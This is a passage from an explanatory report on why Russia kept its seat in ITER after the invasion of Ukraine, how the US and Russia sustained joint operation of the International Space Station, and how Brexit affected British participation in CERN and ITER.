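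The EU shut Russia out of its Horizon and Euratom research programmes, according to *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare* (Andersen, 2026). EUROfusion, the consortium of European fusion laboratories, applied the sanctions to Russian and Belarusian organisations. Some of these organisations probably did the same kind of physics as ITER's Russian suppliers, so the subject of the research cannot explain why Russia stayed in ITER. The treaty is a better explanation, though perhaps not the only one. The EU has also been lenient towards Russia's nuclear industry in other areas, and its members bought €347.9 million of Russian nuclear fuel in 2025, according to Harici.

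### What the war has cost ITER

The clearest problem has been shipping. Russia sent the ring magnet on 1 November 2022, more than eight months into the war, according to Euronews' *Despite tensions, Russia is shipping a giant magnet to France* (2022). Research Professional News' *France-based fusion project is technically exempt from sanctions over the war* described the magnet as "finally" on its way from St Petersburg.

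The EU's auditors suggested that Russia's role in financing and building ITER would lead to delays and higher costs. The European Parliament also raised the issue when it reviewed Fusion for Energy's 2021 accounts, noting with concern that Russia had obligations to deliver to the site. ITER disputed the auditors' view and said that Moscow "assures us of their full support", according to Research Professional News' *Moscow “assures us of their full support”, says nuclear fusion project*.

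In October 2024 Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, travelled to Russia and compared the political situation to crossing a "rough sea". He acknowledged administrative difficulties and problems shipping components but denied that they affected how the project was carried out, according to AFP's *Fusion project with Russia faces 'rough sea'* (2024). Anatoly Krasilnikov, the head of Russia's ITER agency, said his staff had found new routes that took "a little longer" and cost a bit more. Barabaschi thought the pandemic had disrupted deliveries much more than the sanctions had, according to GKMP's *Thermonuclear adventures of Pietro Barabaschi in Russia* (2024), a translated article from Rosatom's magazine.

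Both men had reasons to play down the problems, since Barabaschi needs the Russian parts and Krasilnikov's agency belongs to Rosatom. But the schedule gives their account some support. In 2024 ITER delayed running its magnets at full energy from 2033 to 2036, and the problems that Barabaschi said kept him awake were technical. Sections of the reactor chamber from different members did not line up well, and cooling pipes on the thermal shield had corroded. No public estimate seems to separate the effect of the war from the effect of these faults. Assembly is now ahead of the revised schedule, so late Russian parts do not appear to be holding it up.

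Private fusion companies were also exposed to the sanctions. Science|Business' *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia* cites Axios' reporting that shipments from a Moscow supplier to the American firm Commonwealth Fusion Systems were disrupted in the first weeks of the war.

### Closer ties in 2026

On 4 June 2026 Barabaschi signed a cooperation agreement in St Petersburg with the Kurchatov Institute, where physicists assembled the first tokamak in 1954. The agreement covers exchanges of scientific information, joint research, the training of young scientists and the joint supervision of doctoral students, according to ITER (2026). Barabaschi also accepted an honorary doctorate from the institute and spoke at Russia's main economic forum. The institute's president, Mikhail Kovalchuk, who had welcomed Russia's break with CERN, moderated the session.

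A delegation from the Kurchatov Institute visited the site in France on 15 July to discuss the work, which may include studying disruptions (sudden collapses of the plasma) and runaway electrons, which the collapses can accelerate enough to damage the wall. Russia's science minister, Valery Falkov, arrived the next day with a delegation of 20 and called ITER "a unique space of trust". The group included Rosatom's research director and Grigory Trubnikov, director of the Dubna institute.

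Sputnik reports that in early December Kovalchuk told a congress of young scientists that Russians would take several posts in ITER's management, and that the two sides had agreed on this. The director-general proposes senior staff and the council appoints them, by weighted vote if necessary, so Kovalchuk cannot fill senior posts himself. Under the ITER agreement, the distribution of staff posts should take account of each member's contribution, so a request for more Russians is not unusual in itself. Staff may not take instructions from any government.

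Russia still has its seat because of the treaty, but the treaty did not require ITER to sign anything with the Kurchatov Institute, or ITER's director-general to accept an honour there. ITER's managers may think that good relations keep Russia delivering parts. They may also believe, as Barabaschi has said publicly, that engineers from hostile countries working together is "a source of pride".

### The dispute over military uses

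*The unpeaceful atom* (Lapenko, 2026), written for the Ukrainian energy policy organisation DiXi Group, argues against Russia's role in ITER. Lapenko argues that ITER has become a loophole in the sanctions, giving Russia technology with both civilian and military uses, such as superconducting materials, magnet and cooling systems, and engineering for extreme heat and radiation. Some of the Russian institutes involved also work for the defence sector. Lapenko adds that ITER's legal immunities as an international organisation make it harder to check for sanctions violations.

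Russia pays for about an eleventh of ITER's construction and has the same rights as the other members to what they develop together. The ITER Agreement requires the rules on sharing information and intellectual property to apply equally to all members. Russian state media also present the country's new superconductor industry as a benefit of taking part.

However, Lapenko does not name a case in which technology from ITER ended up in a weapon, or document military ties as closely as Hryn'ova did for Dubna. The ITER agreement allows members to use what they receive through the project only for peaceful purposes, so a proven military use would be a breach, and perhaps one serious enough for the other members to invoke under general treaty law.

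ITER's leadership has answered critics mostly by restating its principles. When reporters in Moscow asked whether policy towards Russia had changed, Barabaschi said "No" and added that seven members working together was in the project's "DNA", according to TASS's *Russia remains integral to ITER project*. The Commission has given the legal answer that Jørgensen gave, and neither response addresses military use.

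The Commission also has a practical reason to avoid a fight. Jan Panek, a senior Commission official, told members of the European Parliament in January 2026 that ITER was still "the core" of the EU's fusion effort (Agence Europe, *According to European Commission regulatory framework for nuclear fusion does not have*). Jørgensen visited the site in September, less than two months after Falkov, and called fusion "a key strategic technology for Europe" (ITER, *A key strategic technology for Europe*). If he is right, the EU would lose more if a quarrel stopped the reactor, but it also has more reason to worry about sharing the results with Russia. Euronews' *The Russian exception* (2026) calls this a dilemma for Brussels.

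### What differed from CERN

Lapenko uses CERN to argue that the main obstacle at ITER is a lack of political will. This is fair criticism of the agreement with the Kurchatov Institute, which ITER could have declined to sign, but it is less convincing on Russia's membership. CERN let its contract with Russia lapse, but ITER's other members have no such contract, because Russia helped found the organisation and signed the same treaty as they did.

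| | Russia at CERN | Russia at ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Observer with a five-year cooperation agreement | Founding member |
| How the others could end it | Written notice before the agreement renewed | No expulsion clause; ending the treaty needs Russia's consent |
| Main contribution | Scientists, plus parts for detectors and upgrades | Parts for 25 systems, plus cash and staff |
| Who else could do the work | Other institutes in the same experiments | New suppliers, after design, production and testing |
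| Outcome | Cooperation ended in November 2024 | Still a full member in December 2026 |

The two organizations also differed politically. CERN's members are mostly European governments that supported sanctions. At ITER, the EU, Japan, South Korea and the United States imposed sanctions after the invasion, while China and India did not. Even if ITER had been able to expel a member by a two-thirds majority, the result would have depended on how votes were counted. The four that imposed sanctions would have fallen short if each of the seven members had one vote. If votes were weighted by contributions to construction, they would have had about 73%, enough to expel Russia over the objections of China and India.

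The second difference is that ITER needed parts from Russia, while CERN, which also received Russian equipment, was mainly concerned about its critical staff. Physicists can change employers and carry on with the same work, but ITER could not move a half-built magnet from St Petersburg to another supplier as easily. CERN could also keep its collider running while it made the change. ITER was still assembling its machine, and a missing part could have held up all later assembly.

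Of the two differences, the legal one probably matters more, because it would protect Russia's seat even if every Russian part were already in France. The undelivered parts help explain why European governments have not looked harder for a way around the treaty, and why the EU wrote the exemption so early in the war. The parts will protect Russia less as it completes its deliveries, but Russia will keep its veto, which covers the extension of the agreement that the main experiments will need on the current schedule.

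## Why did the United States and Russia keep running the space station together?

The United States and Russia kept running the space station together because neither could operate it alone and neither had another station to send its crews to. The station's treaty mattered less than ITER's, since Russia was free to leave. Russian officials have talked about leaving or worse several times since 2014, but the joint flights have continued. The United States needs Russia much less than it did before 2020, and the partnership has become narrower and more strained. Even so, Russia committed in July 2026 to two more years of operation.

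### Which country supplies what

The station consists of a Russian segment and an American one, to which the European and Japanese laboratories are attached. Russia supplies most of the propulsion. At an altitude of about 400 kilometres, air drag lowers the station by roughly two kilometres a month, so it has to be pushed back up. Russian Progress cargo ships have done most of the pushing, and they also bring the propellant. The engines that raise the station also move it out of the way of debris.

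Both countries contribute to attitude control, which keeps the station pointed in the right direction. Normally, four large gyroscopes on the American segment do this using only electricity. But they can absorb only a limited amount of momentum. When they reach that limit, Russian thrusters have to steady the station while the gyroscopes reset, because the American segment has no thrusters of its own.

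The United States supplies most of the station's power from eight large solar wings and sends some of it to the Russian modules. Russia's own panels are much smaller, and in 2007 the partners folded back those on Zarya, the station's first module, to make room for American radiators. Ownership would also make the station hard to divide. A Russian company built Zarya with American money, so the United States owns a module in the Russian segment.

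If Russia stopped firing its engines, the station would probably take a year or two to re-enter the atmosphere from its normal height. The more urgent problem would be keeping the station pointed the right way, because the gyroscopes could reach their limit during a docking or another disturbance. If the station then began to drift, its solar panels would no longer face the Sun properly and it would lose power.

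If the United States stopped supplying electricity to the Russian part of the station, Russia would notice the effects within hours. The station passes through the Earth's shadow about 16 times a day, and its batteries are meant to last only until the next sunrise. The Russian crew would have to switch off experiments and equipment and rely on power from their own solar panels.

The two countries also depend on each other's crew members. At least one American and one Russian have to be aboard at all times to operate the two segments, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026).

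### A treaty that is easy to leave

Article 28 of the 1998 agreement, reproduced in *Article 28 Withdrawal* by Japan's space agency, JAXA, lets any partner state leave at any time with "at least one year's prior written notice". The partners must then try to agree on the terms of the departure before it takes effect, so that the programme can continue.

The agreement has stricter withdrawal rules for Canada, which built the station's robotic arm, than for Russia. It calls the Canadian contribution "an essential part of the Space Station" and requires Canada, if it leaves, to ensure that the United States can keep using the Canadian equipment. Russia has no such obligation, although the station needs Russian engines at least as much as it needs the arm. If Russia gave notice that it was leaving, the other partners would have a year to negotiate for the use of its modules or find a replacement.

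The agreement would therefore have done little to stop Russia from leaving. But in practice, Russia's modules would have been short of power without the American segment, and it had no other station for its cosmonauts.

### What officials said and what they did

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. On 2 April a NASA memo suspended most contact with the Russian government, including visits, meetings, emails and conference calls, but exempted station operations. NASA could not launch its own astronauts at the time, so the exemption served NASA's own interests.

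Dmitry Rogozin, the Russian deputy prime minister responsible for the space industry, was already under American sanctions when he suggested on Twitter that the United States send its astronauts to the station with a trampoline. In May 2014 he said that Russia would reject an American request to operate the station beyond 2020. But Soyuz spacecraft kept carrying Americans, and early in 2015 the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, backed operations until 2024.

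In November 2021 Russia blew up one of its own old satellites in a weapons test. The debris forced the station's crew, including two Russians, to shelter in their spacecraft. Seven months later a Russian Progress cargo ship fired its engines to move the station away from a fragment of the same satellite.

The threats became more serious when Russia invaded Ukraine. On 24 February 2022 Rogozin, by then the head of Roscosmos, responded to new American sanctions by asking who would save the station from an uncontrolled fall onto the United States or Europe. Russian state media circulated a video in which cosmonauts left the American astronaut Mark Vande Hei behind and detached the Russian segment. Vande Hei came home in a Soyuz on 30 March, as planned. In April Rogozin said that normal cooperation would be possible only once the sanctions were lifted, but Progress ships kept raising the station's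 orbit.

Roscosmos carried out some of its threats in 2022. It stopped selling rocket engines to American companies, withdrew its launch crews from Europe's spaceport in French Guiana and ended joint experiments with Germany on the station. Europe broke off ExoMars, its joint Mars mission with Russia. These decisions did harm, but none endangered the station or its crew.

In early July 2022 Roscosmos published photographs of cosmonauts aboard the station with the flags of two Russian-backed separatist regions of Ukraine, and NASA publicly rebuked it. About a week later the two agencies announced an agreement under which Americans fly on Soyuz and Russians fly on American spacecraft, and neither agency pays the other. If an accident grounds one country's spacecraft, the other country's spacecraft can still carry crew who know how to run each segment. President Putin dismissed Rogozin, the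 head of Roscosmos, on the day of the announcement.

Rogozin's successor, Yuri Borisov, told Putin on 26 July that Russia had decided to leave the station "after 2024". He set no date, and Russia did not follow with the formal notice that Article 28 requires for withdrawal. In April 2023 Russia committed to the station until 2028.

NASA could not be sure that the threats were empty, even though most were made in public while engineers in Houston and Moscow kept planning flights. It therefore spent a good deal of money on limiting the damage if they were carried out.

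### How Congress exempted the station from sanctions

Between the space shuttle's last flight in July 2011 and the first crewed flight of SpaceX's Crew Dragon in May 2020, only the Soyuz could take people to the station. NASA paid for its seats, and the price rose from about $21 million each under the early contracts to about $90 million for the last one.

The Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000 barred the US government from paying Roscosmos for work on the station, beyond existing commitments, unless the president could certify that Russia was not helping Iran obtain missiles or weapons of mass destruction. When NASA's right to free seats was about to run out in 2005, Congress amended the law to allow payments until the end of 2011. It later extended the exemption to July 2016, and then, in January 2013, to the end of 2020.

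Congress did something similar in 2017. It passed a broad sanctions law, the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act, but exempted NASA's activities from it.

These exemptions resemble the one the European Union later gave ITER, but the extensions to the Iran law were temporary. Each time one was about to expire, NASA had to show Congress that it still had no spacecraft of its own. The expiry dates may have helped keep up the pressure for an American alternative, though the companies building it finished years late.

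An accident in October 2018 showed the risk of relying on one vehicle. A Soyuz rocket failed two minutes after launch with an American and a Russian aboard. The capsule landed safely, but for almost two months nobody could send a new crew to the station. If the problem had taken much longer to fix, the partners might have had to leave the station empty.

### How the United States reduced its dependence

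The United States has since found substitutes for some of what Russia supplies.

| Task | Position in 2014 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying American crews | Soyuz only | Crew Dragon, plus exchanged seats on Soyuz |
| Raising the orbit | Progress, with help from a European cargo ship that was about to retire | Progress, with two American cargo ships able to help |
| Steadying the station when the gyroscopes reach their limit | Russian thrusters | Still mainly Russian thrusters |
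| Bringing the station down at the end | Progress ships | A SpaceX vehicle that NASA ordered in 2024 |
| Power for the Russian segment | Partly American | Partly American |

Northrop Grumman's Cygnus was the first American cargo ship to raise the station's orbit. It tested a short reboost in 2018 and carried out a full one in June 2022. But Cygnus still relied on Russia and Ukraine at the time, because its usual rocket had Russian engines and a first stage built in Ukraine. After the invasion, the company had to buy launches from SpaceX while it developed a replacement rocket.

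SpaceX's cargo Dragon followed, raising the station's orbit in a test in November 2024. In August 2025 another Dragon brought extra engines and fuel tanks to do this regularly. The 2024 contract for the vehicle that will bring the station down is worth up to $843 million. NASA had expected to use several Progress ships for this, but concluded that they might not be powerful enough to control where such a large object fell.

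The reasons for these projects included safety and business as well as politics, but they still reduced Russia's bargaining power. Rogozin's question about who would stop the station from falling would have been much harder for the United States to answer in 2014 than it would be today.

The United States also has new weak points. Boeing's Starliner was meant to be its second crew vehicle, but it will not carry a crew again until 2028, according to *Next Crewed Boeing Starliner Flight Not Until 2028* (Smith, 2026). For now, NASA depends on SpaceX and the Russian seats. SpaceX intends to phase out its Falcon rockets and Dragon spacecraft, which NASA's safety advisers see as a problem for both the space station and its commercial replacements, according to *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (Smith, 2026). If Dragon retired early or had an accident, NASA might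 need the Soyuz as badly as it did in 2018.

### Did cooperation weaken as the need fell?

If only dependence had held the partners together, cooperation should have weakened after May 2020, when Americans could once again reach orbit without Russia. Some evidence suggests it did. Plans for joint work beyond the station fell through. Russia had discussed joining an American-led station near the Moon, but in March 2021 it signed an agreement with China to build a lunar base instead. The heads of the two space agencies did not meet in person between October 2018 and July 2025. The other partners agreed in 2022 and 2023 to keep the station running until 2030, but Russia committed only until 2028.

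NASA's falling need for Russia is a poor explanation for some of this. The gap between meetings began while NASA was still buying Soyuz seats, and American sanctions on Rogozin made it awkward to meet him. The war also did more damage to the relationship than any new spacecraft could have.

Work on the station itself held up well. In December 2022 a Soyuz docked there lost its coolant, which left the American Frank Rubio and two Russians without a safe way home. Russia sent an empty Soyuz to collect them, and until it arrived, NASA had the Dragon at the station ready to carry Rubio in an emergency.

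NASA made a more surprising choice in 2024, when faults in Starliner stranded two American astronauts on the station. It needed two empty seats on the next Dragon to bring them home, so it removed two Americans from the four-person crew and kept the Russian, Aleksandr Gorbunov. NASA no longer depended on Russia for transport, but it evidently thought that continuing the seat exchange was worth the trouble.

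The worst technical dispute is over the PrK, a small tunnel between the Russian module Zvezda and a docking port. The tunnel has been cracking and leaking air since 2019. NASA and Roscosmos disagree about how serious the leaks are, but they have agreed that whenever anyone opens the tunnel, the crew will close the hatch between the American and Russian segments, with the Americans and Russians each on their own side, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Five ISS Crew Members Temporarily Take Shelter*.

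NASA told Congress in March 2026 that the leaks had stopped, but they soon returned. In the first week of June, Roscosmos found that the tunnel was losing two pounds (about 0.9 kilograms) of air a day and decided to cut away a bracket to reach a suspected crack. NASA thought the method could endanger the structure, so it sent five of the seven people aboard into a Dragon capsule while the two remaining Russians prepared for the work. Roscosmos then called off the repair, took more measurements and later applied more sealant instead. Susan Helms, a former astronaut who chairs NASA's safety panel, praised the decision to shelter the crew, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *ASAP Worries About ISS, GAO Wonders What Comes Next*.

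The episode shows a drawback of the arrangement. NASA could object to the repair and protect its crew, but it could not forbid work on a Russian module, even though a crack in the Russian tunnel endangered everyone on the station.

Cooperation therefore became narrower after 2020 but stayed nearly as reliable. NASA and Roscosmos gave up most of their shared ambitions and kept what the station needed. The United States also still partly depended on Russia, because the station needed Russian thrusters and crew members who could run the Russian segment. Nobody has yet seen how Washington would treat Roscosmos without that dependence.

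### A damaged launch pad and a bombed factory

Russia's ability to reach the station has been in doubt since 27 November 2025. That day a Soyuz carried the American Chris Williams and two Russians into orbit from pad 31/6 at the Baikonur spaceport, which Russia leases from Kazakhstan. Part of the pad tore loose during or after the launch and fell into the trench below. Russia had no other pad from which it could send crews or cargo to the station (Wicho, 2025, *Queda fuera de servicio la única plataforma*). It had stopped using Baikonur's other Soyuz pad in 2019.

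When the accident happened, Williams had just arrived, a new American crew could still fly on a Dragon, and the docked Dragon with the extra engines could raise the station's orbit. A similar accident in 2015 would have cut off everyone's access to the station for months.

Russia repaired the pad, and the first crew to use the repaired pad launched on 14 July 2026, according to Nieuws.nl's *Beschadigd lanceerplatform Bajkonoer weer in gebruik* (2026). Jared Isaacman was there, the first NASA administrator to attend a launch at Baikonur since 2018. Cargo flights have also resumed, and Sputnik reported the launch of another Progress on 24 November.

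In mid-August 2026 Ukraine fired missiles at the Progress Rocket and Space Center in Samara, which makes the Soyuz-2 rocket. The factory was a legitimate target from Ukraine's point of view because Soyuz-2 rockets launch Russia's military satellites, but they also carry American astronauts. Hendrickx (2026) concluded in *An analysis of Ukraine’s missile strike on the Progress rocket factory* that the attack may have caused significant damage but probably achieved only part of its aims.

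Russia now flies crews less often. The July launch was its only one planned for 2026, with two more to follow in 2027, according to Zak's *Soyuz MS-29 mission*. The seat exchanges make this schedule easier to manage. NASA gave the cosmonaut Sergey Teteryatnikov a seat on its next Dragon flight, alongside two Americans and the Canadian Joshua Kutryk.

It is less clear how far ahead the two sides have committed to these exchanges. Dmitry Bakanov, who now runs Roscosmos, said in October that they would continue until 2030 and that the Americans had asked for this, according to the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва's report *В «Роскосмосе» сообщили о продлении перекрёстных полётов на МКС до 2030 года*. NASA's station manager, Dana Weigel, had been more cautious in August. She told reporters that the agencies usually arrange flights 12 to 18 months in advance, Sputnik reported. In November a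 NASA spokesman confirmed an extension, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru. Bakanov's and Weigel's accounts can both be true if the agencies intend to continue until 2030 but book the seats a year or so at a time.

### Retirement and separate successors

When Isaacman and Bakanov agreed on the 2030 retirement date at Baikonur, they also agreed to coordinate their satellites more closely to avoid collisions. That was a new area of cooperation, which is unusual for the two countries at the moment.

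The United States is also considering a later date. A bill that the Senate's commerce committee approved in March 2026 would extend American operations until 30 September 2032, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Landmark NASA Authorization Act*. The House and the president would also have to approve the bill, as The Spokesman-Review noted. If Congress does not finish it before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

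The main reason for an extension is that no replacement for the station is ready. NASA wants to pay to use stations owned by American companies instead of building another one with other governments. It asked companies for proposals on 9 October 2026, according to KWBU's *NASA is decommissioning the ISS* (2026). Aviation Week's *Concerns Loom Amid Space Station Successor Program Delay* reported that some bidders are worried about the schedule and the budget.

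Europe, Japan and Canada may become customers or suppliers of these stations. Russia plans to build its own. Bakanov says the Russian station will be open to partners regardless of the policies of "unfriendly" countries, and Roscosmos has already proposed to South Africa selecting cosmonauts together. No plan would bring the present partners together on a single station.

Isaacman said his talks in July touched on shared technical standards for future American and Russian stations, according to The Moscow Times. Such standards might allow one country's spacecraft to dock at the other's station, which could be useful in an emergency. Unlike with the present station, each country could run its own without the other.

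After more than 25 years of depending on each other, neither government has proposed another such arrangement, and that is a choice on both sides. Dependence kept them from leaving the partnership, but it also gave each a reason to avoid relying on the other in future.

### Why China is not a partner

*Politics of the International Space Station* records that China expressed interest in the station. American law, however, ruled out working with China. The Wolf Amendment, which Congress first passed in April 2011 and has kept renewing, bars NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China's government or with Chinese-owned companies. Narrow exceptions require the FBI to certify that the work poses no risk of passing on sensitive technology. Frank Wolf, the congressman behind the rule, objected to China's human rights record and feared that China would steal American technology.

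Congress had similar complaints about Russia, including the suspicion that Russian organisations were helping Iran to build missiles. Yet in 2011 NASA was paying Russia under an exemption from American law, while a new law kept China out. This was partly because the United States needed Russia, but not China, to keep its astronauts on the station.

Exclusion did not hold China back for long. It launched the first module of its own station, Tiangong, in April 2021 and finished the basic structure the following year. Congress now cites China's progress as a reason to spend more. The Senate Commerce Committee, arguing for the 2026 bill, warned, "If America hesitates, China will fill the void."

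The station is therefore much better evidence about keeping an existing partner through a crisis than about bringing in a rival. The United States and Russia joined their programmes in the 1990s, when relations between them were unusually good and Russia badly needed money. By the time they fell out over Crimea, their modules had been joined for more than a decade. The United States and China have never had a comparable partnership in space, so neither has had to weigh what it would lose by ending one.

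## What did Brexit change for British scientists at CERN and ITER?

Brexit changed very little for British scientists at CERN, but it pushed most British scientists and companies out of ITER. Britain is itself a member of CERN, whereas it took part in ITER only through Euratom, which it left along with the European Union on 31 January 2020. Britain remains outside ITER partly by choice, because its government turned down a later EU offer to let it return.

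### Why little changed at CERN

Britain remained a member of CERN after Brexit because CERN's convention does not require members to belong to the EU. Britain signed the convention in 1953, two decades before it joined what became the EU, and Israel, Norway, Serbia and Switzerland are members of CERN but not of the EU. Leaving CERN would have required separate notice, which Britain never gave. It kept its vote and continued to pay its subscription, and its companies could still bid for CERN contracts. A British physicist, Mark Thomson, became director-general in January 2026.

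Brexit ended Britons' automatic right to live in France, where many CERN staff have homes, though CERN already had arrangements with its host countries for staff from outside the EU. British universities also lost their usual access to EU research grants, which support some work at CERN, until Britain joined the EU's Horizon Europe programme as an associated country in January 2024. None of this affected Britain's standing in the CERN Council. The cuts British physicists faced in 2026 began with a budget problem in Britain.

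### A promise to stay in ITER

Euratom is legally separate from the EU, but EU institutions run it, the EU's Court of Justice has jurisdiction over it, and its treaty requires free movement for nuclear specialists. The Institute for Government, cited in World Nuclear News' *UK and EU continue talks over Euratom* (2023), says all three conflicted with the limits Theresa May and Boris Johnson had set for Brexit.

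When Britain left the EU, the ITER council agreed to honour existing contracts with British staff and suppliers, ITER (2020) reported. On 24 December 2020, British and EU negotiators agreed on a more lasting arrangement, under which Britain would join Fusion for Energy, the EU's ITER agency. The agency admits some countries from outside the EU.

A joint declaration issued with the Brexit trade agreement promised that Britain "shall participate as a member" of Fusion for Energy. Coblentz (2021), in *The UK will remain part of ITER*, wrote that the uncertainty was over and that the "ITER team will remain intact." The agency's *Post Brexit* said British membership would probably take effect after six months.

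The arrangement for Britain to take part in ITER never took effect. The two sides still had to approve it formally, but first they fell out over trade rules for Northern Ireland. That dispute had nothing to do with fusion, but it held up Britain's entry to the EU's research programmes until the two sides settled it in February 2023 with the Windsor Framework.

### What happened while they argued

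British participation declined in the meantime. ITER had hired no British citizens since 2020, according to Research Professional News' *Scientists across the country frozen out of Euratom fusion energy collaborations*. It still employed 21 British scientists on contracts of up to five years, and its spokesman, Laban Coblentz, said they would have to change nationality to renew their contracts. Science|Business reported later in 2023 that the ITER council had so far approved renewals for British staff, so the rule may have been looser in practice.

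British companies were losing work too. ITER had 60 contracts with British firms, most of them due to end in 2023. Fusion for Energy had signed 255 contracts involving Britain between 2009 and 2020, and only 10 were still active. Brexit does not account for the whole drop, since many of those contracts would have finished anyway, but British firms could not bid for new ones to replace them.

The UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), the government's fusion research body, did much better than the universities. It ran the Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion reactor near Oxford that European physicists still needed, so the EUROfusion consortium kept working with it. EUROfusion paid for European researchers to use JET, while Britain paid for its own researchers to use machines on the continent. Thirty-two British universities were involved in EUROfusion in 2020, but by early 2023 they were "completely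 out of the European programme", the consortium's manager, Tony Donné, told Research Professional News.

### The refusal of September 2023

The Windsor Framework removed the political obstacle, but money was still a problem. The European Commission said Britain would not have to pay for 2021 and 2022, when it had been shut out. British ministers also wanted the price to reflect the lasting harm of being shut out. In April 2023 the nuclear minister, Andrew Bowie, complained that the EU had not yet proposed any financial terms for joining Euratom's research programme, World Nuclear News reported.

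On 7 September 2023 the government announced that Britain would join Horizon Europe but stay out of Euratom's research programme, and therefore out of Fusion for Energy. It instead promised up to £650 million by 2027 for a national programme (ITER, 2023). The money was for training, international projects, new facilities to develop fusion fuel, and help in bringing fusion to market, according to UKRO's *UK Government Announces Domestic Alternative to Euratom*.

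Three months later JET ran its last experiments. It had been a European project from the start, and scientists from 28 European countries used it in its final years. In 2023 it produced a record 69 megajoules of fusion energy from 0.2 milligrams of fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *As JET's vital role celebrated ... could UK rejoin Euratom in 2028?*. UKAEA is now dismantling the machine and finding new uses for its parts, which should take until about 2040.

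JET was more than 40 years old when it closed in December 2023, and Brexit probably had little to do with the closure. But the closure weakened Britain's position. JET had been the only working tokamak that could handle tritium, part of ITER's fuel, which gave the rest of Europe a strong reason to find a way around the legal problem. Afterwards, UKAEA could still offer its expertise, but it no longer had a machine that the others couldn't replace.

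### Why Britain could not deal with ITER directly

Britain then asked to work with ITER as an outside partner, as Australia had done since 2016. The Financial Times reported in May 2024 that the EU would not agree unless Britain also joined Euratom's research programme (*EU rebuffs UK attempt to continue collaborating on nuclear fusion experiment*). One EU official said there should be no "cherry picking" of programmes. The contracts of dozens of British scientists at ITER were due to end that August, and the newspaper's sources said ITER could not extend them.

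An arrangement like Australia's would have given Britain much less than it had before Brexit. Outside partners have no vote on ITER's council, and they negotiate access to intellectual property project by project, while full members get all of it by default. Outside partners have usually had a scientific role, so the arrangement might have done little for British manufacturers.

Even if the EU had agreed, Russia could have vetoed a separate British arrangement with ITER. Britain was arming Ukraine at the time, which gave Russia a reason to refuse or to ask for something in return. The EU refused first, so we don't know what Russia would have done. Britain can join through Fusion for Energy without Russian approval, since that is a matter between Britain and the EU.

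### Switzerland left and came back

Switzerland is a useful comparison because it has never belonged to the EU and had a different dispute with it. In May 2021 the Swiss government ended talks on a treaty that would have reset its whole relationship with the EU. The EU stopped treating Switzerland as an associate in its research programmes, and Swiss companies and citizens lost access to new ITER contracts and jobs. Fusion caused neither this dispute nor the one over Northern Ireland. Switzerland stayed in CERN throughout, as Britain did.

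Switzerland returned to Fusion for Energy on 1 January 2026 (Salzarulo, 2026; ITER, 2025), but sources differ on how long it had taken part before. According to a Swiss government article (Salzarulo, 2026), the country joined when the agency was set up in 2007 and was out from 2021 to 2025. ITER (2025) dates Swiss participation through the agency from 2014 to 2020.

In the years between, Swiss physicists lost less than British universities did. The Swiss government paid for fusion research that the EU would otherwise have funded, and it made special agreements with Fusion for Energy so that Switzerland could still contribute to ITER. The Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne stayed in EUROfusion as an affiliate of Germany's Max Planck Society, according to EPFL's *Switzerland regains its place in European fusion research*. The EU seems to have been more flexible with Switzerland, which wanted to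 return, than with Britain after it declined to in 2023, though UKAEA kept a similar link to EUROfusion.

Switzerland returned as part of a general political settlement with the EU. The two sides held about 200 meetings in 2024 and finished negotiating a broad package of agreements that December, according to Fusion for Energy's *EU and Switzerland reach agreement* (2025). They signed the part on research in November 2025 and began applying it provisionally. Switzerland pays a compulsory contribution and can choose again which programmes to join each time the EU starts a new generation of them, according to the Swiss government's *Switzerland and EU sign agreement on Swiss participation in EU programmes* (2025). It also has a seat on Fusion for Energy's governing board.

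In both cases a country lost its place in ITER because of a dispute unrelated to ITER. This is the main risk of indirect membership, where a country takes part through another body that is the legal member. A government can be on good terms with ITER and still lose access because of a dispute with the EU.

The arrangement worked rather well for ITER itself. Euratom still owed the whole European contribution after Britain left, so the other six members did not have to pay more. Greg De Temmerman, a former coordinating scientist at ITER, told Science|Business that people had done a lot of work after the 2016 referendum to keep Brexit from disrupting the project. British companies had helped build the robots that will maintain the reactor, but by 2023 Europe had placed most of its contracts for parts. If Britain had been a full ITER member with its own parts to deliver, its departure would have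 been much harder to manage.

### Was staying out the better choice?

Bowie said in 2024 that rejoining ITER would have diverted time and money from Britain's own plans, and called the refusal "a practical decision", according to Kowatek's *UK spurns European invitation to join ITER nuclear fusion project*. The government argued that British industry had been away from ITER too long to recover its position and that a national programme would be better value.

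Nick Walkden of the Fusion Industry Association, which represents private fusion companies, confirmed that "a lot of high value contracts have gone", and the association supported the government's decision. But British companies were still interested in ITER. They had been unable to bid for contracts since 2020, and Walkden thought the decision "might have been very different" if they had been allowed to. In a statement published by the Science Media Centre, the association also asked the government to seek a new bilateral relationship with ITER.

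Switzerland's experience makes it harder to accept the claim that Britain's absence was irreversible. Switzerland was out for five years, longer than Britain had been in September 2023, and still thought rejoining was worthwhile. It is too early to know how many contracts Swiss firms will win. Joining late may also have been worse for Britain than for Switzerland, if British companies had hoped for the large construction contracts that others had already taken.

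The argument about value is harder to settle, partly because the price of rejoining is unclear. The Financial Times put Britain's share of Fusion for Energy's 2021 to 2025 budget at more than €150 million, based on a total of €1.4 billion. That total looks like the budget of Euratom's research and training programme, which was €1.38 billion for the same five years. Fusion for Energy invested about €5.6 billion between 2018 and 2024, or €800 million a year. If Britain had paid the same share, about 11%, of both the Euratom programme and Fusion for Energy's spending, the bill would have been around €115 million a year. The national programme could spend roughly £150 million a year, so it was not a way to save money.

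The government gained the freedom to spend on the fuel technology and skills it wanted without depending on ITER's schedule, and the change would "almost double" the British budget for fusion research, according to Research Professional News' *Withdrawal from EU’s Euratom nuclear programme enables UK to ‘almost double’ fusion*. UKAEA's *Fusion Futures End of Year Report 2024-2026* (2026) credits the Fusion Futures programme with significant benefits for British fusion, though UKAEA is not a neutral judge of it.

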